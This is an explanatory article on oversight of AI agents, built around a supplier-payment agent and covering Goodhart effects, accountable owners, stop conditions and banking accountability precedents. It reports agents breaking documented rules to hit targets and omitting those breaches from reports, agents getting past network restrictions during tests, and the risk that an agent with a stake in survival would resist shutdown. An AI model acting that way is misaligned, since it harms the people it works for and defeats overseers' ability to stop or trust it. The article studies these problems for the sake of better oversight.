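# Human Oversight of Optimizing AI Agents: Accountable Owners, Independent Checks and Stop Conditions

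## What optimizing agents are and why their oversight needs structure

Human oversight of AI agents is the practice of watching, correcting and, when necessary, stopping AI systems that act on someone's behalf. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats, without anyone scripting the steps. An *optimizing agent* chooses and carries out sequences of actions to raise some measure of success, such as a sales figure or a test score.

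A company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery note, queries any mismatch, and releases the payment through the company's bank. The company scores the agent on invoices cleared per day, which is a reasonable measure because late payment annoys suppliers and a growing backlog usually means trouble. But the score doesn't measure whether the agent pays the right supplier the right amount, once, for goods that arrived. It also doesn't account for the company's strong preference for leaving a strange invoice unpaid for a week over sending the money to a fraudster.

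### Acting for someone else

Economists call this kind of difficulty the *principal-agent problem*. An agent acts for a principal and knows more about the work than the principal does. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the classic account in 1976. The principal spends money on monitoring and the agent spends something on giving assurances, but the agent's decisions still differ somewhat from the ones the principal would have made. Jensen and Meckling called the value lost through this difference the residual loss.

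*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes an artificial agent's divergence from its principal's wishes to two gaps. Human agents diverge because they have their own interests, such as leisure, perks or a bigger department, but artificial agents have no such interests, according to the paper. The first gap is in specification. Nobody can write an objective down completely, and the agent optimizes what is written, so an agent told to quickly resolve support tickets closes them unresolved. The second gap is in information, because the agent acts on material that the principal never sees. The payment agent has both gaps, since its score omits fraud and it reads hundreds of invoices and emails that no manager will open.

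The legal scholar Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that companies lack information about an agent even before it starts work. A company cannot easily learn in advance how an agent will treat an invoice in an unfamiliar format, and afterwards it has to pay someone to check whether the agent cleared the invoices well. Kolt also warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on a system whose decisions people cannot interpret and which acts at enormous speed and scale. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who starts a machine too fast and irrevocable to interrupt had better be quite sure of the purpose they put into it. A bank transfer, for example, is quick to make and hard to reverse.

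### When the measure becomes the target

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. This is Goodhart's law, usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." When clerks paid the suppliers, a high count probably went with tidy bookkeeping, but an agent that searches for whatever raises the count has no reason to preserve that connection.

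A small model shows how much can go wrong without any misconduct at all. Suppose the agent could handle a day's invoices in many different ways. Give each way a score, the number of invoices it clears above or below an ordinary day, and a true value, the number it settles *correctly* above or below an ordinary day. The difference between them is error: bad payments that the count includes, less any good work that the count misses. Now assume that value and error are independent of each other and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero. Then

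expected true value at score x = x · Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

where Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity spreads around its mean. A score of 40 has to come from somewhere, and on average value and error each supply a share of it in proportion to their variances.

| Score | Expected value if Var(value) = 100, Var(error) = 100 | Shortfall | Expected value if Var(value) = 100, Var(error) = 300 | Shortfall |
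|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The shortfall grows in step with the score. This bias comes from choosing the highest score, since the error itself is as likely to understate the value as to overstate it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that decision-makers who pick the option with the highest estimated value should likewise expect to be disappointed, even when every estimate is unbiased.

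The more options an agent compares, the more the best score tends to overstate the true value. With both variances at 100, an agent that compares ten ways of working and takes the best-scoring one will, on average, get a score of about 22 and a true value of about 11. If it compares a thousand, the averages rise to about 46 and 23. The company gains from the extra search, but the gap between the score on its dashboard and the value it receives doubles, from about 11 to about 23.

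This is the mild case, because true value still rises with the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derived a slightly more general version of the formula and then found behaviour that it cannot produce. They used one large model in place of human judgment, trained smaller models to predict its scores, and optimized language models to score well on the smaller models. The large model's score, which stood for true value, rose at first and then fell. Either the smaller models' errors violated the formula's assumptions or some other mechanism caused the fall.

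The assumptions might fail in the payment case. If the agent skips the comparison with the delivery note, the count goes up because the work gets worse, so error and value move in opposite directions. Their covariance, c, is then negative, and the multiplier on x becomes (Var(value) + c) / (Var(value) + Var(error) + 2c). With variances of 100 and 300 and a covariance of −120, a score of 40 implies an expected true value of −5, so the day that looks best is worse than an ordinary one. A lemma in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) puts an exact limit on this effect. In the normal model, raising the score still raises the value as long as value varies more than error does. A company can therefore benefit just by measuring better.

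El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), found that normally distributed errors weaken the link between score and value only very slowly, but that errors with heavier tails, where enormous errors are rare but more likely, can turn it negative among the top scores. For the payment agent, the obvious enormous error is approving everything. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), use the term *extremal* Goodhart for optimization that leaves the range in which measure and goal went together, and *regressional* Goodhart for the milder divergence shown in the table. They think the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply when a system scales up.

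### Rules that agents read and break

Telling an agent the rules does not ensure that it follows them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 agents in 40 simulated workplaces. In each, the instructions stated ethical, legal or safety limits, the task carried a performance target, and the agent could reach the target by breaking the limits. A panel of AI models then judged what each agent had done. The share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from 0.0% for the best model to 62.8% for the worst, and nine of the twelve were at 25% or above. The worst model broke the limits in 69.2% of runs when the prompt demanded the result, and still did so in 56.4% when the prompt only described the target and what depended on it.

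Li and colleagues designed every scenario to put the target in conflict with the limits, and they warn against reading these figures as estimates of what happens in deployment. Newer models have also replaced some of those they tested, but this offers little reassurance, because they found that violations rose between older and newer models in four product families and fell in five.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent experiment that comes closer to the payment agent. It put the rule in an internal document, as companies usually do, and some of its tasks involved payments that lacked a required second signature. The 12 openly available models tested broke the documented rule in 32.2% of runs on average, and in 43.6% when the software around the agent pressed it to keep going until it had finished. Under the same pressure, the figure was 8.5% when the user's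 own request stated the rule. Ignorance of the rule does not explain the difference, because in 98.3% of the violations under pressure, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before it first used a work tool. Final reports often failed to disclose the violation, so a manager who relied on them would have missed many violations.

Results varied widely between models (1.0% to 89.7% for documented rules under pressure), and Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary systems. They also made every approver unavailable, so stopping was the only way to comply. Still, a company whose only safeguard is a two-signature rule in its finance manual is relying on something that fails quite often.

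### In, on and out of the loop

The usual proposal is to keep a "human in the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase back to at least a 1965 review for NASA, and the debate on autonomous weapons made the three-way version familiar. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) defines a weapon with a human *in* the loop as one that uses force only on a human command. A weapon with a human *on* the loop acts by itself, but an operator can override it, and one with a human *out of* the loop acts without human input. In accounts payable, the equivalents are that a clerk approves each payment before it leaves, that payments leave after an hour unless the clerk blocks them, or that payments leave without the clerk's involvement.

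Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish more sharply between "in" and "on" the loop. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce an output without them, and on the loop if it runs by default but they can stop it. The distinction matters most when the clerk is ill or distracted, because invoices pile up if the clerk is in the loop, but payments still go out if the clerk is only on it. Baum and Laux also divide on-the-loop oversight by timing. Someone can watch in real time, review logs periodically, or set limits before the agent acts, and only the person watching in real time can catch a particular payment. They suggest that limits set in advance may still be workable where agents act too quickly for anyone to react.

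DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop these labels. He objects that whether someone is in the loop depends on how one defines the process. A manager who switches on a payments agent each morning is in the loop if the process is "run the payments department", but not if it is "pay this invoice". He also objects that the labels set no standard for the quality of human involvement. Human Rights Watch had already conceded something similar by treating an on-the-loop weapon with very limited supervision as effectively out of the loop.

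The volume of an agent's work can be enough to make human review ineffective. If the agent clears 600 invoices a day and a proper check takes one minute, the clerk needs ten hours to review them all, so she will start approving invoices without checking them properly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe this as approval fatigue and argue that agents produce actions faster than users can meaningfully review them. They also point to evidence that long use of automation erodes the skills a reviewer needs. The clerk's oversight therefore weakens over time even though her role in the process stays the same.

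### A stop button and someone to press it

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws a distinction that the loop vocabulary leaves out, between technical and institutional control. *Technical control* means that people can monitor, constrain or stop the system. *Institutional control* means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should.

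Suppose the company's bank provides a button that suspends the agent within a second. This gives the company excellent technical control, but any one of several other problems could make the button useless. On a Friday afternoon, the clerk notices thirty payments to an account she does not recognise. She lacks information, because she cannot tell whether a supplier has changed banks. She also lacks authority, because only the finance director may press the button. The director lacks independence, because the director's bonus depends on the clearance rate. The response also comes too late, because the payments settle before the director rings back.

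A similar information problem occurred at OpenAI in 2026, when agents under evaluation got past network restrictions. OpenAI's own engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. Institutional advantages in turn depend on technical control, since a director who has every such advantage but no working stop button can only issue an order that nobody can carry out.

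### Three conditions that depend on each other

Oversight of an optimizing agent must therefore meet three requirements. An identifiable person, the agent's *owner*, must answer for it and have the power to change or stop it. The checks on the agent must not fail for the same reasons as the agent or each other. And someone must set enforceable conditions in advance for stopping the agent. Companies often meet one of these requirements and treat it as a substitute for the others, which does not work.

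An owner needs independent information to judge whether a system kept to its goal. Li, Liu and colleagues prove in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) that if two runs of a system can leave identical records although the system kept to its goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both. For example, a genuine invoice and a good forgery may leave the same log. Adding more monitors of that log doesn't help, and someone has to telephone the supplier. Independence also depends on which agent is being checked. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ghanem treats it as a property of the reviewer and the agent together, so a reviewer may be independent of one agent but share the blind spots of another.

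A check is only advisory if it cannot lead to the agent being stopped. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out that a validator may inspect the final result but have no authority to halt anything. A request for confirmation that arrives after the payment also comes too late. They examined 63 public papers, manuals and similar documents about agent systems. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37, the points at which someone could intervene in 6, the independence of the validator in 4, and means of recovery in 2. These documents offer far more help with reconstructing a bad payment than with preventing one, though private controls, about which Shi and DiFranzo make no claims, may well be better.

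A stop condition may go unused if nobody is responsible for acting on it. Suppose the company's rule is to halt the agent if more than twenty payments in a day go to new accounts. The agent passes that limit at two in the morning, and an alert goes to a shared mailbox. Halting would certainly lead to late fees and angry suppliers, while fraud is only a possibility, and each person who reads the alert can assume that the decision is somebody else's. The agent will not halt itself, because its goal is to clear invoices and it can't clear any once halted.

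The company can probably leave people out of the stop for the first few minutes and automate it, but somebody still had to set the threshold at twenty rather than two hundred, and somebody has to decide on Monday whether the agent runs again. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, rules move discretion rather than remove it, into defining the trigger, measuring it and verifying that it has tripped. If nobody owns those decisions, the easiest response to a troublesome alarm is to raise the threshold.

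## A named owner for every agent

Suppose a spreadsheet lists Ruth Hallam, the head of accounts payable, as the payment agent's owner. The listing alone doesn't change what she can see or do. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, requires more of an owner. Before an agent can affect any outside system, a named person or role must approve its scope, know how the company observes its actions, have a practical way to stop it, and accept responsibility for investigating and repairing any damage. Rosenbacke and colleagues are stricter, requiring the owner to be a person rather than a committee, a function or a job title. Their version seems better, because a job can stay vacant for months while the agent keeps paying invoices.

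### What an owner needs

An owner needs authority above all. Hallam must be able to narrow the agent's permissions or cut off its access to the bank, and at least one person must hold *stop authority*, the power to halt the agent without anyone else's consent. The company can test whether she has this authority by asking her to suspend the agent on a normal working day and counting the people she has to call first. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop as "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has ever used or tested it.

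She also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the bank's own list of payments, and enough competence to understand it. The company can measure that competence fairly easily. Raftari suggests mixing forbidden or ambiguous requests in with the genuine ones, then recording how many the approver correctly rejects and how long each decision takes. A high approval rate isn't evidence of competence, since an approver who clicks "yes" to everything has one too.

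Time is the easiest requirement for companies to overlook. Hallam owns one agent. A finance director who owned forty would need twenty hours a week to give each one half an hour, so in practice most of them would have no owner.

Finally, the owner must have something to lose. Rosenbacke and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of control, and it is the main reason an agent cannot be its own owner.

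### Explanations and consequences

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) compares an agent with a human operator. The human knows while deciding that they could lose their job or professional standing over a bad choice, but the agent has neither to lose. Engineers may retrain it or remove its tools after an accident, but this only repairs a machine and doesn't deter it at the moment of choice. The people and organisations around the agent bear the consequences, a mismatch DeBardeleben calls *accountability asymmetry*.

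The law holds companies responsible for autopilots, which have no careers to lose either, and DeBardeleben thinks the same approach is part of the answer for agents. But liability applies only after harm has occurred, so it prevents harm only if it leads the company to add controls that operate before the agent acts. DeBardeleben doubts that developers could solve the problem by giving agents something to lose, because a system with a stake in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its faults.

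So the consequences have to fall on a person who can change the agent beforehand, and that takes more than answerability. *Answerability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision. *Accountability* adds the possibility of consequences, which for Rosenbacke and colleagues may be a correction, a repair, a change to the institution or a sanction. If Hallam tells the board why thirty payments went to a fraudster, but the board has no way to tighten the agent's limits, compensate anyone or cut a bonus, she has been answerable but not accountable.

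Harsh consequences can make an owner too cautious. If Hallam would lose her job over one fraudulent payment but face no consequences for a hundred late ones, she will sensibly have the agent refer almost every invoice to the clerk, who cannot check 600 a day. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. They propose that reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome, by asking whether the owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and avoided interfering with the critic. They admit that this only reduces the problem. Consequences also have to fall on someone who could have stopped the agent, since blaming a clerk who lacked that power deters nobody.

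### The agent register

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an agent as an instruction that keeps running after the person who gave it has moved on. The agent stores the instruction but not its purpose. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents, while only a fifth had any procedure for shutting down old ones. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues advise treating its figures as rough.

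Their remedy is a register with four entries for each agent. The first is the named owner.

The second is a one-line purpose, which the owner writes personally. Hallam might write "pay approved suppliers the right amount, once, for goods that arrived", but the agent's score counts invoices cleared per day. Anyone who later suspects that the agent is optimizing for the score instead of the purpose can compare its behaviour with her sentence.

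The third entry lists the agent's permissions, which should be no wider than its purpose requires. To pay approved suppliers, the agent has to read invoices and release payments to accounts already on file. It doesn't need to edit a supplier's bank details, so it shouldn't have permission to.

The fourth is an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. This prevents an agent that everybody has forgotten from running indefinitely. An agent that expires over the Christmas holidays leaves suppliers unpaid, so Hallam should choose the date with that in mind.

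Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the system monitoring the agent should log the agent's actions, never the agent itself. They compare the whole arrangement to a power of attorney, a written document that gives a named person limited control, which the giver can revoke.

A register only covers the agents that people enter in it, and the problem in the survey was agents that nobody had told the company about. A company can prevent much of this by refusing to issue passwords or bank access to any agent that isn't in the register. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's response to a consultation by the international Financial Stability Board, includes the similar aim of giving each agent a unique identity that the company can trace and no more access than its approved task requires.

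### The decision record

The register shows who owns the agent but not why it has its powers. To document the reasons, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record of each consequential decision that includes the evidence and its source, any challenge raised beforehand, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and the outcome.

Suppose Hallam wants to raise the largest payment the agent may release by itself from £5,000 to £20,000. An analyst supplies the evidence, three months of figures showing hardly any errors. An accountant in the treasury team objects that the figures include no invoice above £5,000, because the agent has never been allowed to pay one. Hallam decides to keep the £5,000 limit and, for a month, have the agent prepare larger payments for a clerk to release. The record's entry under reversibility is that she can withdraw this arrangement in a minute,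 but the company could not easily recall a £20,000 transfer. The outcome entry stays blank until the month is over.

The accountant's objection was useful because it came before the limit went up. If someone had logged it a week afterwards, the record would still show that the company had heard dissent, but too late to change anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this a subtle way for the whole scheme to fail, since the paperwork would look almost the same. An early written record also helps because whether people recall having had doubts will depend on whether a fraud followed. An owner who must answer an objection in writing before signing also cannot claim later that no one raised it.

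The challenger needs some protection. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the role to go to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going through. In their version for AI laboratories, an independent supervisor reads the full record, and the public sees a summary that omits the challengers' names but names any owner who overrides a warning. They also suggest counting the decisions that changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than counting how often anyone pressed the stop button.

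Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. They want companies to keep a record of every decision that a frontier AI system is involved in. At 600 invoices a day, this would bring back the clerk's impossible workload in a new form. It is more practical to record the decisions that set the agent's powers and let software enforce those powers on each payment.

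### The autonomy authorization record

Raftari takes this approach to accountability, requiring named people to set the *action envelope*, meaning the actions that the agent may take without asking and the limits on them. These people must also enforce the envelope independently, review exceptions and answer for foreseeable effects, but they don't have to approve every routine step. A single document, the *autonomy authorization record*, links the agent's objective and model version to its permissions, its limits and the people responsible.

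Raftari developed the record after studying incidents in 2026 in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Such a test often involves a developer that provides the model and an outside evaluator that runs the test, so Raftari has each appoint an owner. The developer's *programme owner* is accountable for the agent's use, and the evaluator's *environment owner* is responsible for the setting in which it runs. A *security lead* confirms that the agent's boundaries hold and has the authority to stop it. An *incident lead* notifies the people affected, preserves the evidence and coordinates repairs.

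Hallam's company could adapt the record as follows.

| Field | Entry for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Objective | Pay approved suppliers the right amount, once, for goods that arrived |
| Model and version | The exact version tested on 2 March, with automatic updates switched off |
| Evaluator | Internal audit, using 400 past invoices, 40 of them known to be faulty |
| Approved targets | The 310 suppliers on the approved list, each at the bank account on file |
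| Tools and credentials | Can read invoices, orders and delivery notes, email suppliers, and release payments up to £5,000; cannot edit supplier records |
| Network routes | Invoice system, company email and the bank's payment service only |
| Duration | 1 April to 30 September |
| Budget | £300,000 in payments and £150 in computing costs per day |
| Monitoring coverage | All payments, compared every hour with the bank's own list |
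| Stop conditions | More than twenty payments in a day to accounts added in the past month; loss of the bank's list |
| Programme owner | Ruth Hallam, head of accounts payable |
| Environment owner | Owen Pryce, finance systems manager |
| Security lead | Dina Farouk, information security manager, who can suspend the agent alone |
| Incident lead | Martin Oakes, risk manager |

Before the agent starts, the owners sign the record and test the boundary for themselves, for instance by attempting a payment to an account that isn't on the list. While the agent runs, software outside its control compares each consequential action with the signed scope. Raftari writes the rule as a product of four conditions, each equal to 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't:

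Allow(action) = [action is permitted] × [target is approved] × [risk is below the threshold] × [authorisation is still valid]

The action is blocked if any condition scores 0. If the agent tries to pay a familiar supplier £900 on 1 October, the first three conditions hold, but the authorisation expired the day before, so the product is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 and the payment does not go through. After an incident, the agent restarts only when someone has tested the correction, and the record shows who approved the restart.

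Raftari allows a small team to combine the roles. Making Hallam the security lead as well would be unwise, because the only person able to stop the agent would then be the one with the target for cleared invoices. More generally, the framework is conceptual, as Raftari acknowledges, and nobody has yet tested it. It is also based on unusually capable hacking agents with some of their safeguards removed, which are very different from an agent that handles accounts payable.

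### When ownership passes on

At the end of the month, the payment agent might start five helper agents to clear a backlog. If each helper receives a copy of its £300,000 daily budget, the six agents can together pay out £1.8 million a day, six times what Hallam authorised. The budget therefore has to be tied to her authorisation, so that all six agents draw on the same £300,000. No helper should hold a permission that the original agent lacks or keep running after the original agent's expiry date, and suspending the original agent should suspend them all. Hallam owns the helpers too, since they exist only because of the powers she signed for. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has its own standard for AI agents, also says that financial firms should assess sub-agents and delegated authority as parts of the system.

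A haulier's agent may confirm that the goods arrived, and a supplier's agent may send a corrected invoice. Hallam can't stop either of these agents, so she can't be their owner in any useful sense. Each company has to name an owner for its own agent, and a contract has to cover dealings between them. Raftari recommends that contracts between developers and evaluators define what the agent may touch, require checks before it runs, set deadlines for reporting incidents and preserve evidence for a joint investigation. Those terms would also suit Hallam and the haulier quite well. She remains responsible for her decision to release money based on the haulier's message.

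When Hallam resigns, her successor should become the agent's owner only after reading the record, including any warnings Hallam overrode, testing the stop and signing. If nobody has signed by Hallam's last day, the agent should pause. If the company forgets to pause it, the expiry date will eventually halt it. Hallam's name stays on the decisions she made. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on this so that a company cannot erase the record of who was responsible by replacing the person.

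A model update may change the agent more than a new owner would, even though it can look like routine maintenance. Li and colleagues found that a newer model may break rules more often than the one it replaces. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a new model version or provider, different instructions, new tools, wider permissions, a higher transaction limit and a weaker monitoring system. The company using the agent can reassess only the affected parts if it can show that the rest is unchanged. If a change takes the agent outside its approved limits, the company must decide again whether to use it at all. When there is a new version, Hallam runs the 400 test invoices again before she signs. She can do this only if the vendor tells her about the new version, so the contract should require it to.

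### Bankers who answer by name

Nobody has measured whether named owners make AI agents safer. The closest large precedent is in British finance, where regulators have tied responsibilities to named individuals since 2016. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It argued that nobody is accountable unless a specific individual is.

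The result was the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains how it works. Regulators approve the people who hold a firm's most senior roles. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm draws up a map of how these fit together. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, including the work they delegate. On the day the regime began, Andrew Bailey, who then led the regulator, said that "you can delegate tasks but you cannot delegate responsibility", as Leasing Life reported. The firm itself certifies the fitness of a larger group of staff below the senior managers every year.

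Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB when the bank's move to a new computer system in 2018 disrupted services for its customers. An outside supplier did much of the work. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the outsourcing properly. According to the law firm Linklaters, this was the first enforcement of a conduct rule specific to senior managers. Hallam's position resembles Abarca's, since she too answers for work she doesn't carry out herself. But the fine came five years after the failure, and the bank paid £48.65 million, roughly 600 times as much.

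Some evidence suggests that the regime changed how bankers behave. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said that it had brought meaningful improvements. But they were answering their own regulator, which itself advised caution about the results, and Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the sample covered less than a tenth of the industry. An independent survey of bank employees is more persuasive. The share who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. That rise is real but modest, and the survey had no comparison group and a changing set of participants.

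The regime has produced few disciplinary cases. In about four and a half years, firms notified the Prudential Regulation Authority of only 16 conduct breaches by senior managers, across about 7,850 senior roles. Firms cut pay after nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018, but the regulator could not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, counted a single penalty by then, worth a fraction of the banker's annual pay, and worried that regulators were wasting a good design. She also acknowledged that there might be few cases because the regime had prevented misconduct, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

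Research from elsewhere strengthens the case for personal exposure. Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, studied a similar Australian regime through a survey and 41 interviews in 15 organisations, and found that executives felt more accountable and managed risk more diligently. These findings are largely self-reported. Evidence closer to an experiment comes from nineteenth-century New England, where new laws shielded a married woman's property from her husband's creditors. A bank president who married after the change therefore had less to lose if the bank failed. Research published by the Cato Institute found that these presidents' banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s.

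*Choosing To Fail* (Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee, 2026) examines California after the Panic of 1893, where owners of state banks had unlimited liability for their banks' debts. Presidents with more of their own wealth at risk were more likely to close a troubled bank early and in an orderly way. The same liability also made credit shrink further in downturns, and Hallam might become similarly overcautious if one fraud could end her career. Personal risk seems to change decisions, but these bankers could lose their fortunes, and a rare fine five years later is a much weaker threat.

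HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to remove the annual certification of lower-ranking staff from UK statute, on the ground that several statutory requirements have not improved governance or conduct. Some firms reported that yearly renewal involved thousands of assessments, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. Renewing agents before they expire could easily become a formality too if an owner renews forty of them in one afternoon.

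The government says it will keep individual accountability for senior managers, but some respondents warned HM Treasury that cutting too many senior roles could leave some risks without a clear owner and give the remaining managers more than they could handle. A company that registers one executive as the owner of all its agents would have both problems.

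## How unclear ownership undermines oversight

Ownership can fail when one executive is responsible for too many agents, but also when an agent has no owner or has so many part-owners that none is accountable for the whole. An owner may also be blamed for an agent they can't control, or be able to stop an agent but earn more by letting it run.

### Agents that nobody owns

Companies end up with ownerless agents more often by accident than by choice. For example, someone in accounts writes a script to chase missing invoices, connects it to a language model, gives it their own password and then changes jobs. The script keeps running, and its error messages go to an inbox that nobody opens.

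The survey that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite on unapproved agents comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation that questioned 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. The 82% were those whose organisation had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. For 41%, this had happened more than once. Such agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripts. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe them as agents that nobody had approved, but an unknown agent is not necessarily unapproved. A marketing department may have approved one without the security team knowing, so some of these agents probably had good owners.

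Token Security, the vendor that paid for the survey, also helped write the questions, which is another reason to treat the percentages as rough. Still, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents. If both percentages cover the whole sample, at least half of respondents were highly confident and had also found a stray agent, although some may have become confident because they had just found it. Only 11% said they automatically block an agent's action when it exceeds its scope, while 38% require a person's approval, which is little use if the agent has no owner to ask. A better estimate would require searching companies' networks for agents and asking who is accountable for each one, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

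A company may also know about an agent but deny responsibility for its mistakes. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, posted elsewhere on its website, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

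In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this argument. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for its answers. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply easily to a payment agent that uses its company's bank account.

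### The responsibility gap

Air Canada could have prevented the error by checking the chatbot against the airline's own policy. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is instead about harm that nobody could have foreseen. It starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do.

The operating manual for an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect that.

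A machine that learns while it works disrupts this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed. The building's manager only switched it on. Nobody had enough control over the lift to be fairly held responsible, and Matthias calls such cases the *responsibility gap*. He doesn't think a human checker can close it, because people use many of these machines precisely where no expert is available or where events move too fast for an expert to check.

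The argument is most persuasive about blame for a particular act. If an odd invoice format causes the agent to pay a supplier twice, Ruth Hallam may have been unable to foresee it. But she decided that the agent could release up to £5,000 without approval. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) object to the word "autonomous" for this reason. Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for a being that can give itself moral principles. Blaming an accident on an agent's autonomy blurs these meanings and distracts from the people who trained the agent, set its permissions and deployed it.

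This narrows the gap considerably but doesn't close it, because an agent can still do unforeseeable harm within sensible limits set by a careful owner. Someone then has to bear the loss even though no one is at fault. Matthias notes that societies already share such losses through taxation and insurance.

### Many hands

Often, the difficulty is that too many people had *some* control. Suppose a data service gives the payment agent an out-of-date account number for a supplier. The model doesn't flag the error. The software firm that built the agent made a second lookup optional, and Owen Pryce, the finance systems manager, left the option off. The money goes to a stranger, and each party can truthfully say that its part worked as specified. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands* in 1980.

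Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that agents make the problem worse by spreading knowledge and control, as well as responsibility, across companies. A company that uses an agent may have a duty to manage its risks but depend on suppliers for the necessary information, and it may also lack the technical means to override the agent. Firms that make an agent's tools are a particular weak point because they are neither model providers nor system providers under the European Union's AI Act, so their customers have to rely mainly on contracts. After an accident, the evidence may be spread across several companies' logs. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that a central public body pool the information regulators already collect. Hallam's company could do something similar on a small scale by including a right to the relevant logs in each contract.

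Sharing the power to stop an agent can also make each person less willing to use it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem, the *volunteer's dilemma*, in 1985. Suppose *n* people can each halt the payment agent. Halting it costs the person who does so an amount *c*, in trouble and complaints. If nobody halts it, each of them loses a larger amount, *b*. Someone who acts loses *c* for certain, while someone who waits loses *b* only if the other *n* − 1 people wait too. If everyone waits with the same probability *q*, acting and waiting are equally attractive when

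c = b · q^(n−1)

which makes the probability that nobody acts

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the burden of acting is a quarter of the harm from the disaster, the probability that nobody acts is about 6% with two people, 18% with five and 21% with ten. A person alone always acts, because the burden is smaller than the harm.

In laboratory experiments that Goeree, Holt and Smith published in 2017, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer at all, which contradicts it. Having more people can therefore help, at least when everyone knows about the danger and can end it. The part-owners of an agent often lack both the knowledge and the power that the participants had. A company can probably combine the benefits of having more people and clear ownership by giving several people the power to stop the agent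 and making one of them accountable for failing to stop it.

### Blame without power

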